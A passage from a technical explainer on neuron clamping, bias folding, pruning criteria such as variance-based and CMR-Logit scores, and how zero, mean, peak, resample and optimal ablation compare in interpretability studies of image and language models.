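The proof requires everything that takes input from the neuron to be a linear function of it plus a constant, and c to be the same wherever the next layer applies its weights. In practice, these conditions may not hold.

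Llama and many other recent language models have no biases in their MLP layers. Clamping a neuron to zero requires no bias, because its contribution to the layer's output, c·W_j, is then zero. Clamping it to any other constant requires adding a bias vector to the layer's output, which may mean changing the model's code. One vector is enough for any number of clamped neurons in that layer.

A bias adds the same value at every token, so it can't reproduce a clamp that covers only the last token or uses different values at different tokens. Convolutional networks have a similar problem at the edges of an image. Suppose the next layer applies a 3 × 3 filter to a feature map clamped at c. In the middle of the image, the map contributes c times the sum of the filter's nine weights. At a corner, many networks fill the missing part of the window with zeros, so only four weights count. A single bias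 therefore matches the clamp exactly only away from the edges.

An MLP neuron in a standard transformer passes its activation straight to a linear projection, so we can fold a clamped value exactly into that projection's bias. The residual stream is the same either way, so later layers normalize it identically. But if we clamp an entry of the residual stream itself to c, normalization divides c by a number that varies with the input before the next layer receives it, so we can't fold it into a bias as a constant. Batch normalization, common in convolutional networks, is easier to handle because it uses stored averages after training. If training resumes, however, it subtracts each batch's mean again, which cancels any constant we folded into the bias just before it.

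### Neurons that are already constant

Some ReLU neurons output zero on every input a network can receive, so deleting them doesn't change the network's output. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, call a ReLU neuron stably inactive if its pre-activation is never positive on any valid input. In the example network, u would be stably inactive if x1 were always between 0 and 1 and x2 were always at least 1, because its pre-activation, 2x1 − x2 − 1, would then be at most zero.

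A ReLU neuron is stably active if its pre-activation is never negative, which makes its output linear in its inputs. If its incoming weights are a linear combination of those of other stably active neurons in the layer, its output is the same combination of their outputs plus a constant. We can then delete it and adjust the other neurons' outgoing weights to compensate. If the neuron has no incoming weights, only the constant remains, and the procedure reduces to bias folding. For example, after h1 loses its incoming weight and outputs 1, we can delete it and set the biases of u and v to −1.

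Proving that a neuron is stable is hard because we have to show that no valid input changes its state, whereas one input that turns it on and another that turns it off are enough to prove that it isn't stable. Serra and colleagues first run the training data to find neurons that are always on or always off for that data. An optimization program then searches for an input that puts as many of these neurons as possible into the state not yet seen, and removes those neurons from the candidates. It repeats this until no such input exists, at which point the remaining neurons are provably stable. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, this was 183 times faster at the median than an earlier method.

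On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large networks that had been trained with a penalty on the size of their weights and were as accurate as ordinary ones. Without the penalty, almost nothing could be removed exactly. The method also doesn't scale to very large networks. The largest tested had five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800.

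An alternative that takes less computation is to treat every neuron that never changed state on the training data as stable. This selected between 32% and 42% of the neurons, depending on the dataset, and only about 1% of those changed state on the test images. This method loses the guarantee, but the error seems small, at least for test images that resemble the training data.

### Different aims

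Pruning is usually meant to save memory and computation, so the best candidates are the neurons that matter least. Researchers who clamp neurons are often looking for the ones that matter most, such as those behind the true-or-false verdicts in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. A ranking made for one purpose can be used in reverse for the other, but only to the extent that its scores predict the effect of changing each neuron.

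Clamping a neuron doesn't by itself save computation or memory. The software typically computes the neuron's activation and then overwrites it, which takes slightly longer than an ordinary run. We save both by folding the constant into the next layer's bias and deleting the neuron.

Deleting individual weights doesn't necessarily save much time either, because it leaves a matrix of the same size with zeros scattered through it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neuron Merging* that this brings no real speed-up without specialized hardware or software. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, leaving smaller matrices that ordinary hardware can process faster.

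### How to choose what to prune

Weight pruning is usually traced to *Optimal Brain Damage*, a paper that Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla presented in 1989, although others were already pruning small weights around that time. LeCun and his co-authors wanted to delete the weights that would raise the training loss least. The gradient is of little help here, because training has already brought it close to zero. They therefore used the second derivative h_k, which measures how sharply the loss curves as weight k changes. Setting a weight of size w_k to zero then raises the loss by about

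½ × h_k × w_k²

This criterion allows removing a large weight if the loss is flat in its direction, and may require keeping a small one. The formula treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for cases where deleting two weights together does more or less harm than the sum of deleting each alone.

Magnitude pruning, a simpler method, deletes the smallest weights first. Serra and colleagues found that some connections to and from stably inactive neurons had such large weights that magnitude pruning would have kept them until 99% of all connections were gone, even though deleting them changes nothing.

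#### Variance-based pruning

When we replace a neuron with a constant folded into the bias, the error depends on how far the neuron's activation strays from that constant. In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) use this idea to prune trained networks. They run data through the network and record the mean and variance of every MLP neuron, then delete the neurons with the lowest variance across all layers and fold their means into the biases. Replacing a neuron with its mean produces an average squared error in its activation equal to its variance, so deleting the lowest-variance neurons minimizes the total error in the activations. It doesn't necessarily minimize the error in the network's output, because the neurons' outgoing weights may differ in size.

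The main test case is DeiT-Base, a transformer that classifies photographs with 81.73% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark. Removing 20% of its MLP neurons, with no further training, lowered accuracy to 80.87% and made the model 13% smaller and 1.11 times as fast. Removing 55% lowered accuracy to 57.58%, but ten epochs of fine-tuning (ten more passes through the training data) raised it to 80.67%. The resulting model was 36% smaller than the original and 1.44 times as fast.

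They also tested the choice of neurons and the folding separately, with half of the MLP neurons removed each time:

| Neurons chosen by variance | Means folded into biases | Accuracy right after pruning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 55.19% | 80.23% |
| Yes | No | 26.04% | 80.62% |
| Yes | Yes | 66.40% | 80.99% |

The last two rows compare clamping the same neurons at zero and at their means. The choice of constant alone made a difference of 40 percentage points before fine-tuning, but only 0.37 points after it. The initial gap makes sense because low variance doesn't imply a mean near zero. A neuron that always outputs 100 has no variance and ranks first for removal, but deleting it without folding takes a large constant away from the next layer.

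Where the variance is measured also matters. When Berisha and colleagues ranked neurons by pre-activation variance instead, accuracy right after pruning was 0.43%. DeiT's nonlinearity squeezes all negative pre-activations into a narrow range just below zero, so a neuron whose pre-activations vary a lot can have a nearly constant output.

#### A common score for different methods

Asiaee treats variance-based pruning as one case of a more general estimate. Let g and h be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to a neuron's activation a on a given input. Clamping the neuron at c then changes the loss by about the average over inputs of

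g × (c − a) + ½ × h × (c − a)²

The first term is the gradient estimate from the previous section, applied to the loss, and the second corrects it for curvature. A neuron's score is the minimum of this average over all c. If g is zero and h is the same for every input, the best c is the mean and the score is proportional to the variance, which is the criterion used in variance-based pruning.

A different case arises if we try to preserve the network's logits instead of its loss. When the logits depend linearly on the neuron, the best constant is again the mean, but the score is

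variance of a_j × sum of squared weights out of j

Asiaee calls this version CMR-Logit. In the example network, h1 has a variance of 2.67 over the three inputs and its squared outgoing weights sum to 5, for a score of 13.3. For h2, the variance is 0.67 and the sum is 10, for a score of 6.7. Neurons u and v make the rest of this network nonlinear, so the scores are only a rough guide, but here they rank the two neurons correctly. Holding h2 at its mean changes the three outputs by +3, −4 and 0, and the squares of these changes sum to 25. Holding h1 at its mean changes the outputs by +2, 0 and −6, for a sum of 40.

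Pruning by variance alone would also remove h2, but this depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose we multiply the weight into h2 by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10. The network's outputs stay the same, because a ReLU passes on the factor of 10 and the outgoing weights cancel it. The variance of h2 rises by a factor of 100, to 66.7, so variance-based pruning would remove h1 instead. The CMR-Logit score stays at 6.7, because the sum of squared outgoing weights falls by the same factor.

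Asiaee tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. He rescaled each of the 256 neurons before the output layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, then compared the half that each method would keep before and after the rescaling. Overlap was the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either, which is about one third for two random halves. Variance-based selection scored 0.35, no better than chance, and CMR-Logit scored 1.0. A larger network trained on CIFAR-100 gave a similar result.

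The perfect score follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly shows how much rescaling can distort variance-based pruning. It's less clear how much this matters in practice, since training doesn't usually leave neurons with scales that differ by random factors of up to 10,000. On the CIFAR-10 network without rescaling, Asiaee swapped in activations from other images and checked whether the pruned and original networks still picked the same class. With three quarters of the neurons kept, the two networks agreed 85.8% of the time for CMR-Logit and 85.0% for variance-based pruning, a difference within the noise.

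The exact rescaling also doesn't work for DeiT, because multiplying the input to its nonlinearity by 10 doesn't multiply the output by 10, as it would with a ReLU. It does work for the gated MLPs in many language models, where we can multiply the ungated sum by any nonzero factor and divide the outgoing weights by the same factor.

#### Replacing a neuron with another neuron

Asiaee's framework also allows a linear function of the remaining neurons to replace the pruned one. The replacement varies with the input, so this is no longer a clamp, but it still folds into the next layer. Kim and colleagues use a simple version that replaces the pruned neuron with a multiple of one remaining neuron. If the incoming weights and bias of one ReLU neuron are exactly twice those of another, its output is always twice as large. We can double its outgoing weights, add them to those of the other neuron,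 and delete it without changing the network's output. Where no exact multiple exists, they use the remaining neuron whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction. With batch normalization, they also have to consider the normalization parameters, because two identical filters can produce different outputs.

Their method needs no data. It removed 64% of the parameters from VGG-16, a convolutional network, and kept 93.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. But a more flexible replacement isn't always better. When Asiaee fitted linear replacements in a small version of DeiT, accuracy before fine-tuning fell to between 2.6% and 4.4%, far below the accuracy with random pruning.

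All of these scores need care because they usually rate neurons one at a time, and the best constant for a neuron clamped alone may not be the best when many others are clamped too. Asiaee also fitted the best constant for each neuron separately under the full formula, then applied all the constants together. In the small DeiT, this lowered accuracy to between 71.6% and 76.1%, whereas clamping the neurons with the lowest CMR-Logit scores to their means left it almost unchanged. On the CIFAR-10 network, fitting the constants jointly reduced the problem.

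### Fine-tuning and reversibility

Fine-tuning can hide the difference between a good and a bad choice of neurons to prune. Asiaee pruned the MLP in the last block of the small DeiT, then fine-tuned each pruned model for ten epochs. Before pruning, the model had 84.62% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | 75% of neurons kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMR-Logit | 85.16% | 84.78% | 84.88% |
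| Variance-based | 84.50% | 85.00% | 84.70% |
| Random | 84.68% | 84.82% | 85.30% |

Random pruning did as well as the others and produced the best result of the experiment. Each cell had only one run, so differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little. The test was also easy, since it affected only one block out of twelve, and all three of these methods scored between 83.2% and 84.6% even before fine-tuning. Berisha and colleagues, who pruned every block, found a somewhat larger benefit from choosing neurons by variance, 0.76 points after fine-tuning. We can't learn much from either result about what the deleted neurons did in the original network, because the remaining neurons could adapt during fine-tuning to replace them.

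Researchers who clamp a neuron to measure its contribution don't normally retrain the network while the clamp is in place. They want to know what the trained network loses, and retraining would change the network they are measuring.

A clamp is also easier to undo, because it leaves the neuron's weights in place. Once we have folded the constant into the bias and deleted the neuron, we need saved copies of its weights and the old bias to restore the original network. If we then fine-tune, the other weights change too, so we need a copy of the whole network.

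A clamped network and its folded version compute the same function but respond differently to fine-tuning. Folding makes the clamped neuron's constant contribution part of a single bias, while in the clamped network training can change both the bias and the neuron's outgoing weight, either of which shifts the next neuron's input by a constant. Under plain gradient descent, their combined contribution moves 1 + c² times as fast as the folded bias, where c is the clamped value, or ten times as fast for c = 3. With a clamp at zero, the neuron's weights don't change, because its output weights are multiplied by zero and its input weights have no effect.

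Fine-tuning can also undo the deletion of weights. If we only set the weights out of h1 to zero, h1 is still active, so training will generally make those weights nonzero again. Pruning software therefore either keeps them at zero with a mask or removes them from the network.

### Weight lesions in language models

Researchers also delete weights to find out what parts of a network do, much as others ablate activations. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) deleted weights in five language models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about one billion parameters. They wanted to see whether the damaged models would show symptoms similar to those of aphasia, a loss of language abilities after brain damage.

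Each lesion set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Four of the seven matrices belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a layer attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it carries over. The other three belong to the gated MLP: the gate matrix, the "up" matrix, which computes the ungated sum, and the "down" matrix, which contains the neurons' output weights. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the damaged models' answers to 20 prompts for 21 symptoms. The full dataset has 112,426 answers.

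Some of these lesions are equivalent to clamps. Since the models have no biases in these layers, deleting the whole gate, up or down matrix should have the same effect as clamping every MLP neuron in the layer at zero. Deleting the whole value or output matrix likewise removes everything the attention layer adds to the residual stream. Deleting the whole query or key matrix instead makes the layer attend equally to all the tokens available to it. Roll and colleagues found that query and key lesions had similar effects, as did value and output lesions, which is partly what one would expect from this algebra. The partial lesions generally have no equivalent clamp, because most neurons still respond to the input but with some of their connections missing, like h1 without its weight to u.

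Attention and MLP lesions caused symptoms about equally often, in 56.8% and 59.4% of answers, but the kinds of symptoms differed somewhat. MLP lesions led to more answers that were vague, formulaic or off topic, while attention lesions did relatively more damage to fluency and the form of words. This difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that had changed the models' predictions by similar amounts, although they could check this in only two of the models.

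Lesions in early layers did the most damage, and those in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect on symptoms. In a model with seven billion parameters, lesions to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the difference between attention and MLP lesions appeared only when several layers were damaged at once. Symptoms are a much coarser measure than changes in logits, so their absence doesn't show that the lesions left the model's predictions unchanged.

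The damaged models didn't closely resemble people with aphasia. They got stuck repeating themselves in 43.4% of answers, compared with 10.9% of the human texts, which included some from people without aphasia. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human texts but only 0.3% of the models' answers. Some of the repetition may have occurred because the models always chose the most probable next word, which encourages loops.

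Because setting weights to zero is a crude intervention, Roll and colleagues also tried replacing them with the average weight of the matrix, in one model and some of its layers, and got similar results. Variance-based pruning instead replaces a neuron's activation with its mean, so the neuron no longer varies at all. A neuron whose incoming weights all have the same value still varies with the sum of its inputs.

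## How does a fixed clamp compare with other ablation methods?

So far we have mostly held neurons at zero or at their mean. Researchers also use other constants and replacements that vary from input to input. The choice can change how important a neuron appears. In the example network, ablating h1 looks about three times as harmful when we set it to zero as when we set it to its mean.

### The methods and their formulas

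In the table, a_j(x) is the neuron's ordinary activation on input x. The same formulas apply to an attention head or a whole layer, with vectors in place of single numbers.

| Method | Replacement for a_j(x) | Is it a clamp? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Yes |
| Mean ablation | The average of a_j over the reference data | Yes |
| Peak ablation | The most common value of a_j in the reference data | Yes |
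| Optimal ablation | The constant c with the lowest average loss | Yes |
| Resample ablation | a_j(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random | No |
| Counterfactual patching | a_j(x_cf), where x_cf is an edited copy of x | No |
| Added noise | a_j(x) + ε, where ε is random | No |
| Removing a direction | A weighted sum of several activations takes the value c | Yes, of a combination of neurons |
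| Cutting one connection | One later neuron receives c, and the rest still receive a_j(x) | Only for that later neuron |

Resample ablation normally draws a new input for every run. If the experimenter draws once and reuses the value, the ablation becomes a clamp at a randomly chosen constant. Gong and colleagues did this when they checked whether their search for backup heads depended on the replacement. They kept one value per head so that they could compare the intact and damaged networks under the same conditions.

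Counterfactual patching replaces an activation with the one the model computes on an edited prompt. For "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the edited prompt might change only the two names. The patched activation then still fits the sentence's grammar and length, and it still depends on the original input. An activation with added noise also depends on the original input, because the original activation remains part of the sum, and later layers may recover some of it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore call these two methods "partial ablation". They use "total ablation" only for replacements that are independent of the input, such as any constant or a value from a randomly drawn input.

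Removing a direction acts on several neurons at once. If a is the vector of activations and v is a vector of length one, the new activations are

a′ = a + (c − v · a) v

so that v · a′ = c on every input. When v points along a single neuron's axis, this is an ordinary clamp. Suppose instead that v weights two neurons equally and c is zero. Activations of 4 and 2 then become 1 and −1. Their sum is now zero, while the difference between them is still 2. The example also shows that the method can give a ReLU neuron a negative output, which it never has in an ordinary run. Setting c to the average of v · a removes the variation along the direction but keeps its usual level.

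Cutting a connection changes what one later neuron receives. Holding h1 at 3 for u only changes the outputs for A, B and C by 0, 0 and −4. Holding it at 3 for v only changes them by +2, 0 and −2. Clamping h1 for both gives the sums, +2, 0 and −6, because the output is u minus v. With more layers before the output, the effects of separate cuts generally don't add up. Deleting a weight is the same as holding the earlier neuron at 0 for one later neuron.

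### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can harm a network. Deletion removes the information that the activation carried about the input. Spoofing inserts information that is false or that contradicts what the rest of the network has computed. A spoofed value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or push later layers into states that never arose in training.

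The first section's network for finding the larger of two numbers gives an example of the contradictory kind. On the input (3, 5), neuron A outputs zero, which means that x is not larger than y. Clamping neuron B to zero means that y is not larger than x either, which can be true only if the numbers are equal. With A and B both at zero, both numbers stay in the final sum, so the network returns 3 + 5 = 8 instead of 5. Part of this error comes from losing B's information, and part comes from B's clamped value contradicting the other neurons.

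Every total ablation deletes all the information in the activation, so differences between total methods must come from spoofing. Li and Janson conclude that we should measure a component's importance with the replacement value that increases the loss least. Any extra loss under another method comes from the replacement value, not from losing the information that the component carried.

### Why the best constant can't lose to a random replacement

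Let g(c) be the average loss over all inputs when we hold the neuron at c, and let c* be the constant that minimizes g. Suppose a method instead replaces the activation with a random value R, drawn independently of the input.

R is drawn independently of the input, so the runs in which R equals some value r contain an ordinary mix of inputs, and their average loss is g(r). The method's overall loss is therefore the average of g(r) over the values that R takes. That average can't be lower than g(c*), the smallest value of g, so the best constant does at least as well as the random replacement.

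The argument fails when the replacement depends on the input. In the extreme case, a replacement that copies a_j(x) leaves the network unchanged and adds no loss. The argument also holds only for the loss and inputs that define g, so the best constant for one task may be poor for another.

The example network has only three inputs, so we can check the result by hand. Here the loss is the squared change in the output.

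| h1 replaced with | Change for A | Change for B | Change for C | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −10 | 42 |
| 1, 3 or 5 at random | 0, +2 or +8 | −4, 0 or +4 | −9, −6 or 0 | 24.1 |
| 3 (the mean) | +2 | 0 | −6 | 13.3 |
| 3.55 (the best constant) | +3.6 | +1.1 | −4.4 | 11.2 |

Holding h1 at 1, 3 and 5 gives losses of 32.3, 13.3 and 26.7, and resampling gives their average, 24.1. By Li and Janson's reasoning, at least 30.8 of the loss of 42 under zero ablation comes from spoofing. The remaining 11.2 may not all come from deletion, since even the best constant may give later neurons false information.

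The mean would be the best constant if the output changed at the same rate on every input. With a constant slope s, the mean squared change is

s² × (variance of a_j + (c − mean of a_j)²)

for a clamp at c, which is smallest at the mean. Resampling would cost 2s² × variance, exactly twice as much as the mean. Zero would be worse than resampling whenever the squared mean exceeded the variance. For h1 the squared mean is 9 and the variance only 2.67, which is why zero does so badly.

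The actual network is nonlinear in h1. Raising h1 from 1 to 3 on input A moves the output by only 2, because u stays off, whereas lowering it from 5 to 3 on input C moves the output by 6. The constant that minimizes the average squared change is therefore a little above 3, which makes the errors on A and B larger but the error on C smaller. If we average the absolute changes instead, large errors count for less and the best constant is exactly 3.

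### Optimal ablation in GPT-2

A real network has no simple formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. Their loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's, not from the correct answers.

They compared six replacements in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task that involves completing sentences about people such as "Mary and John". They ablated attention heads and MLP layers one at a time, so each constant was a vector rather than a single neuron's value. The second column gives the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under the other method, for the median component. The third shows how closely a method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual patching, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

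| Method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over edited prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual patching | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using the best constant instead of zero would have avoided about nine tenths of the loss without giving the model any information about the particular prompt. Zero ablation also ranked the components most differently from counterfactual patching, so it doesn't just inflate every score by the same factor. Counterfactual patching came closest to the optimal loss. It may benefit from leaving some information in place, but the proof doesn't cover it, so its loss could have been lower than the best constant's.

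The gap also matters when researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can perform a task by itself. They ablate everything outside the candidate circuit and measure how well the rest performs the task. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under counterfactual patching, 62% less than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resampling.

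Under the older methods, automatic searches found circuits that were smaller than those researchers had worked out by hand and had 70% to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the automatically found circuits had 29% less loss than hand-made circuits of the same size on the "Mary and John" task and 42% less on a task about comparing years. Li and Janson take the smaller gap as a sign that spoofing by the ablated components had made the hand-made circuits look worse than they were.

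The losses may also be low because, when hundreds of connections are cut, the fitted constants can produce part of the behaviour themselves. In the task about years, the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. A constant that always makes high numbers more likely would lower the loss without any comparison of years. This still counts as total ablation because the constant contains no information about the particular prompt, but some of the performance attributed to the circuit would come from the constant. The mean over the task's prompts can have the same effect, though it isn't tuned to do so.

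Li and Janson also compared a constant with added noise as ways to corrupt tokens in causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, causal tracing corrupts the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", then restores one part of the network at a time to see how much of the lost probability of "Paris" comes back. On such prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and a fitted constant lowered it to 8.7%. The constant also separated the layers that mattered from those that didn't more clearly. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers recovered at most 20.2% of the loss with noise and at most 42.6% with the constant, while restoring groups centred around layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

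Optimal ablation takes more work than the other methods. The best constants depend on what else is ablated, as Asiaee's separately fitted constants showed, but a search through thousands of candidate circuits can't refit them for each one. Recent work still often uses simpler replacements. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, calls zero arbitrary and lists optimal ablation among the alternatives, but uses zero for its main experiments and the mean to check them.

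### Peak ablation

A neuron's mean activation can be a value that the neuron never outputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth. Its mean is 1, so mean ablation changes its activation on every input. Peak ablation holds the neuron at its most common value, 0, so its activation changes on only one input in ten. The average squared error in the activation is slightly higher with peak ablation (10 instead of 9), but the network never receives an unfamiliar value from this neuron.

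In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed clamping a neuron to its peak, the midpoint of the fullest bin when its activations are sorted into narrow bins. They assumed that neurons have a default value and depart from it when they detect something. The neurons they studied are the numbers that attention heads compute just before projecting their output back to the residual stream. Most of these vary symmetrically around zero, so the mean and the peak are often close to zero. A minority peak elsewhere or have two peaks.

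They ablated randomly chosen neurons in four models, using three different selections for each model. The table gives accuracy with half of the neurons ablated. ViT is an image classifier. For the two language models, accuracy is the share of tokens they predict correctly.

| Method | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 60.05% | 73.04% | 80.32% |
| Peak | 51.30% | 52.55% | 47.72% |
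| Mean | 49.71% | 51.10% | 48.65% |
| Zero | 48.03% | 48.69% | 48.65% |
| Best resampling variant | 27.01% | 24.83% | 39.29% |

The peak did slightly better than the mean in both language models and in the fourth model, OPT 1.3B. In ViT, the differences between the constants were within the noise. The peak isn't always the best choice. With 90% of its neurons ablated, RoBERTa kept 11.20% accuracy with zero, 10.46% with the mean and 6.37% with the peak.

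Resampling did much worse, but Pochinkov and colleagues used an unusually harsh version of it. They took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, text written by another model or random pixels, instead of from ordinary inputs. They didn't test optimal ablation. By the proof above, a constant fitted to the same loss and data would do at least as well as the peak, so peak ablation's advantage is that it needs only a histogram.

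### Zero or the mean?

#### Massive activations

The clearest evidence against setting activations to zero comes from a few very large values in the residual stream of language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a short prompt through LLaMA2-7B and found that at most four of the about 40,000 residual stream values at a given layer were far larger than the rest. The largest was around 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. These values appear in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Fixing one of them therefore clamps a single entry at a single token rather than an MLP neuron.

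These massive values hardly change with the input. The largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The experimenters replaced the massive values once, at the layer where they first appear, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives less probability to the actual next token.

| Model and replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, ordinary | 5.47 | 68.95% |
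| Massive values at 0 | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive values at their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, ordinary | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive values at 0 | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive values at their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary-sized activations to zero caused no drop. Sun and colleagues conclude that the massive activations act as biases. Later attention layers attend mostly to the tokens that hold them, and copy nearly the same information from those tokens for every input. Removing a massive activation changes the output of normalization at its token, which changes the keys and values that all later attention layers compute there.

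The damage from setting massive activations to zero varies between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They also included the start-of-text token that models normally receive, which the earlier experiments had left out by default. The table gives WikiText perplexity for six of the models.

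| Model | Ordinary | Massive values at 0 | Massive values at their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Clamping to the mean was harmless in all six models, but clamping to zero ranged from catastrophic to almost harmless, even within the Gemma-2 family. Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly predicts which models will collapse.

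A fixed value can preserve a model's performance without being the best value. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that the tokens with massive activations have very similar internal states across different inputs. The paper treats this consistency as excessive and reports that an intervention to relax it improved performance on several tasks.

#### Reward models

One case in favour of clamping to zero comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models to prefer helpful answers, harmless answers or both. They used six base models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and trained each version with three random seeds. They then ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation and tested how often each model still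 preferred the answer that people had chosen, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

They found zero ablation more stable and used it for their main experiments. Across the eighteen combinations of base model and training goal, they reported variances of 0.06 to 4.63 with zero ablation and 3.27 to 42.69 with mean ablation. Zero ablation was not consistently less harmful, though, since mean ablation left accuracy higher in nine of the combinations and lower in the other nine.

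With zero ablation, half of the results fell between 48% and 53%, so the results were stable partly because many models ended up close to guessing. With mean ablation, the GPT-2 Large model trained for harmlessness scored 79.38%, up from 72.10% without ablation. But the SmolLM2-360M model trained for both goals fell from 68.54% to 6.69%, which means it almost always preferred the answer that people had rejected.

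It isn't clear why the mean was so erratic. A constant added equally to the scores of both answers cancels when we compare them, so the choice of constant can matter here only through nonlinear steps such as later layers and normalization. Gating may also contribute. SmolLM2 has gated neurons, and Tanwar and Atanasova define a neuron's activation as the value of its gate. Holding the gate at zero clamps the neuron's output, but holding it at a nonzero mean doesn't. Gating can't be the full explanation, because the mean also gave less consistent results in the GPT-2 models, which have no gates.

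García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found zero ablation less reliable than mean ablation in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. They went through GPT-2 Small from the last layer to the first and removed each component whose ablation changed the predictions by less than a set threshold. On the task of predicting the last letter of an acronym, such as the "O" in "CEO", zero ablation could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed, and repeated runs with the same threshold gave different results. With mean ablation, a model 33% smaller than the original had perfect accuracy with only two attention heads and all the MLP layers.

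Earlier work on image classifiers by Morcos and colleagues found that clamping neurons to their mean did more harm than clamping them to zero, so neither constant is safer in general. Massive activations are an extreme case because they have a huge mean and vary very little, so zero is the worst of the usual constants and the mean is nearly perfect.

#### When the choice matters less

Replacing outputs with zero or with their mean often has similar effects when researchers ablate a few very important components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the mean, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer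 of GPT-2 Small ranked highest for recalling facts whether outputs were replaced with zero, the mean or outputs from another prompt, though the size of the effects depended on the replacement.

Scores for less prominent components can vary more with the choice of replacement. Gong and colleagues tried to find GPT-2 Small's backup heads by ablating each head alone. This method scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the main heads gave a stable ranking under all three replacements.

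The choice of replacement value matters most when the experimenter ablates nearly everything. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) first identified the components behind a model's predictions and replaced them with zero, the mean or resampled values. The rates at which this broke the prediction differed by at most seven percentage points across the three methods. The paper then kept only those components and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero but only 3% with resampling. The result with zero makes the kept components look like a more complete circuit than they are, because many of the discarded components normally lower the predicted token's logit. Zeroing them removes that effect and can raise the logit above its value in the intact model.

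The replacement value can also change which search method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared ways of finding the components behind a model's output. Some gradient-based methods did well when the other components received values from another prompt, but much less well when those components were set to zero.

### Which question does each method answer?

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average over the reference data and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zero ablation of a component that acts as a bias therefore has a large effect, and mean ablation has almost none. Both results are valid because zero ablation measures the effect of removing the whole contribution, and mean ablation measures the effect of stopping it from varying.

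This difference affected the choice of method in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models. In a pilot on competition mathematics, mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of five heads, so the main experiments used zero ablation. The paper treats a large effect as evidence that the model needs the heads in some form, not as an exact measure of what they do.

Optimal ablation measures how well the rest of the network could perform without information from the component. It uses the constant that gives the lowest loss, so if the loss is still high, a badly chosen constant can't be the cause. Peak ablation shows the effect of holding a neuron at its most common activation, which is useful for neurons that are usually inactive.

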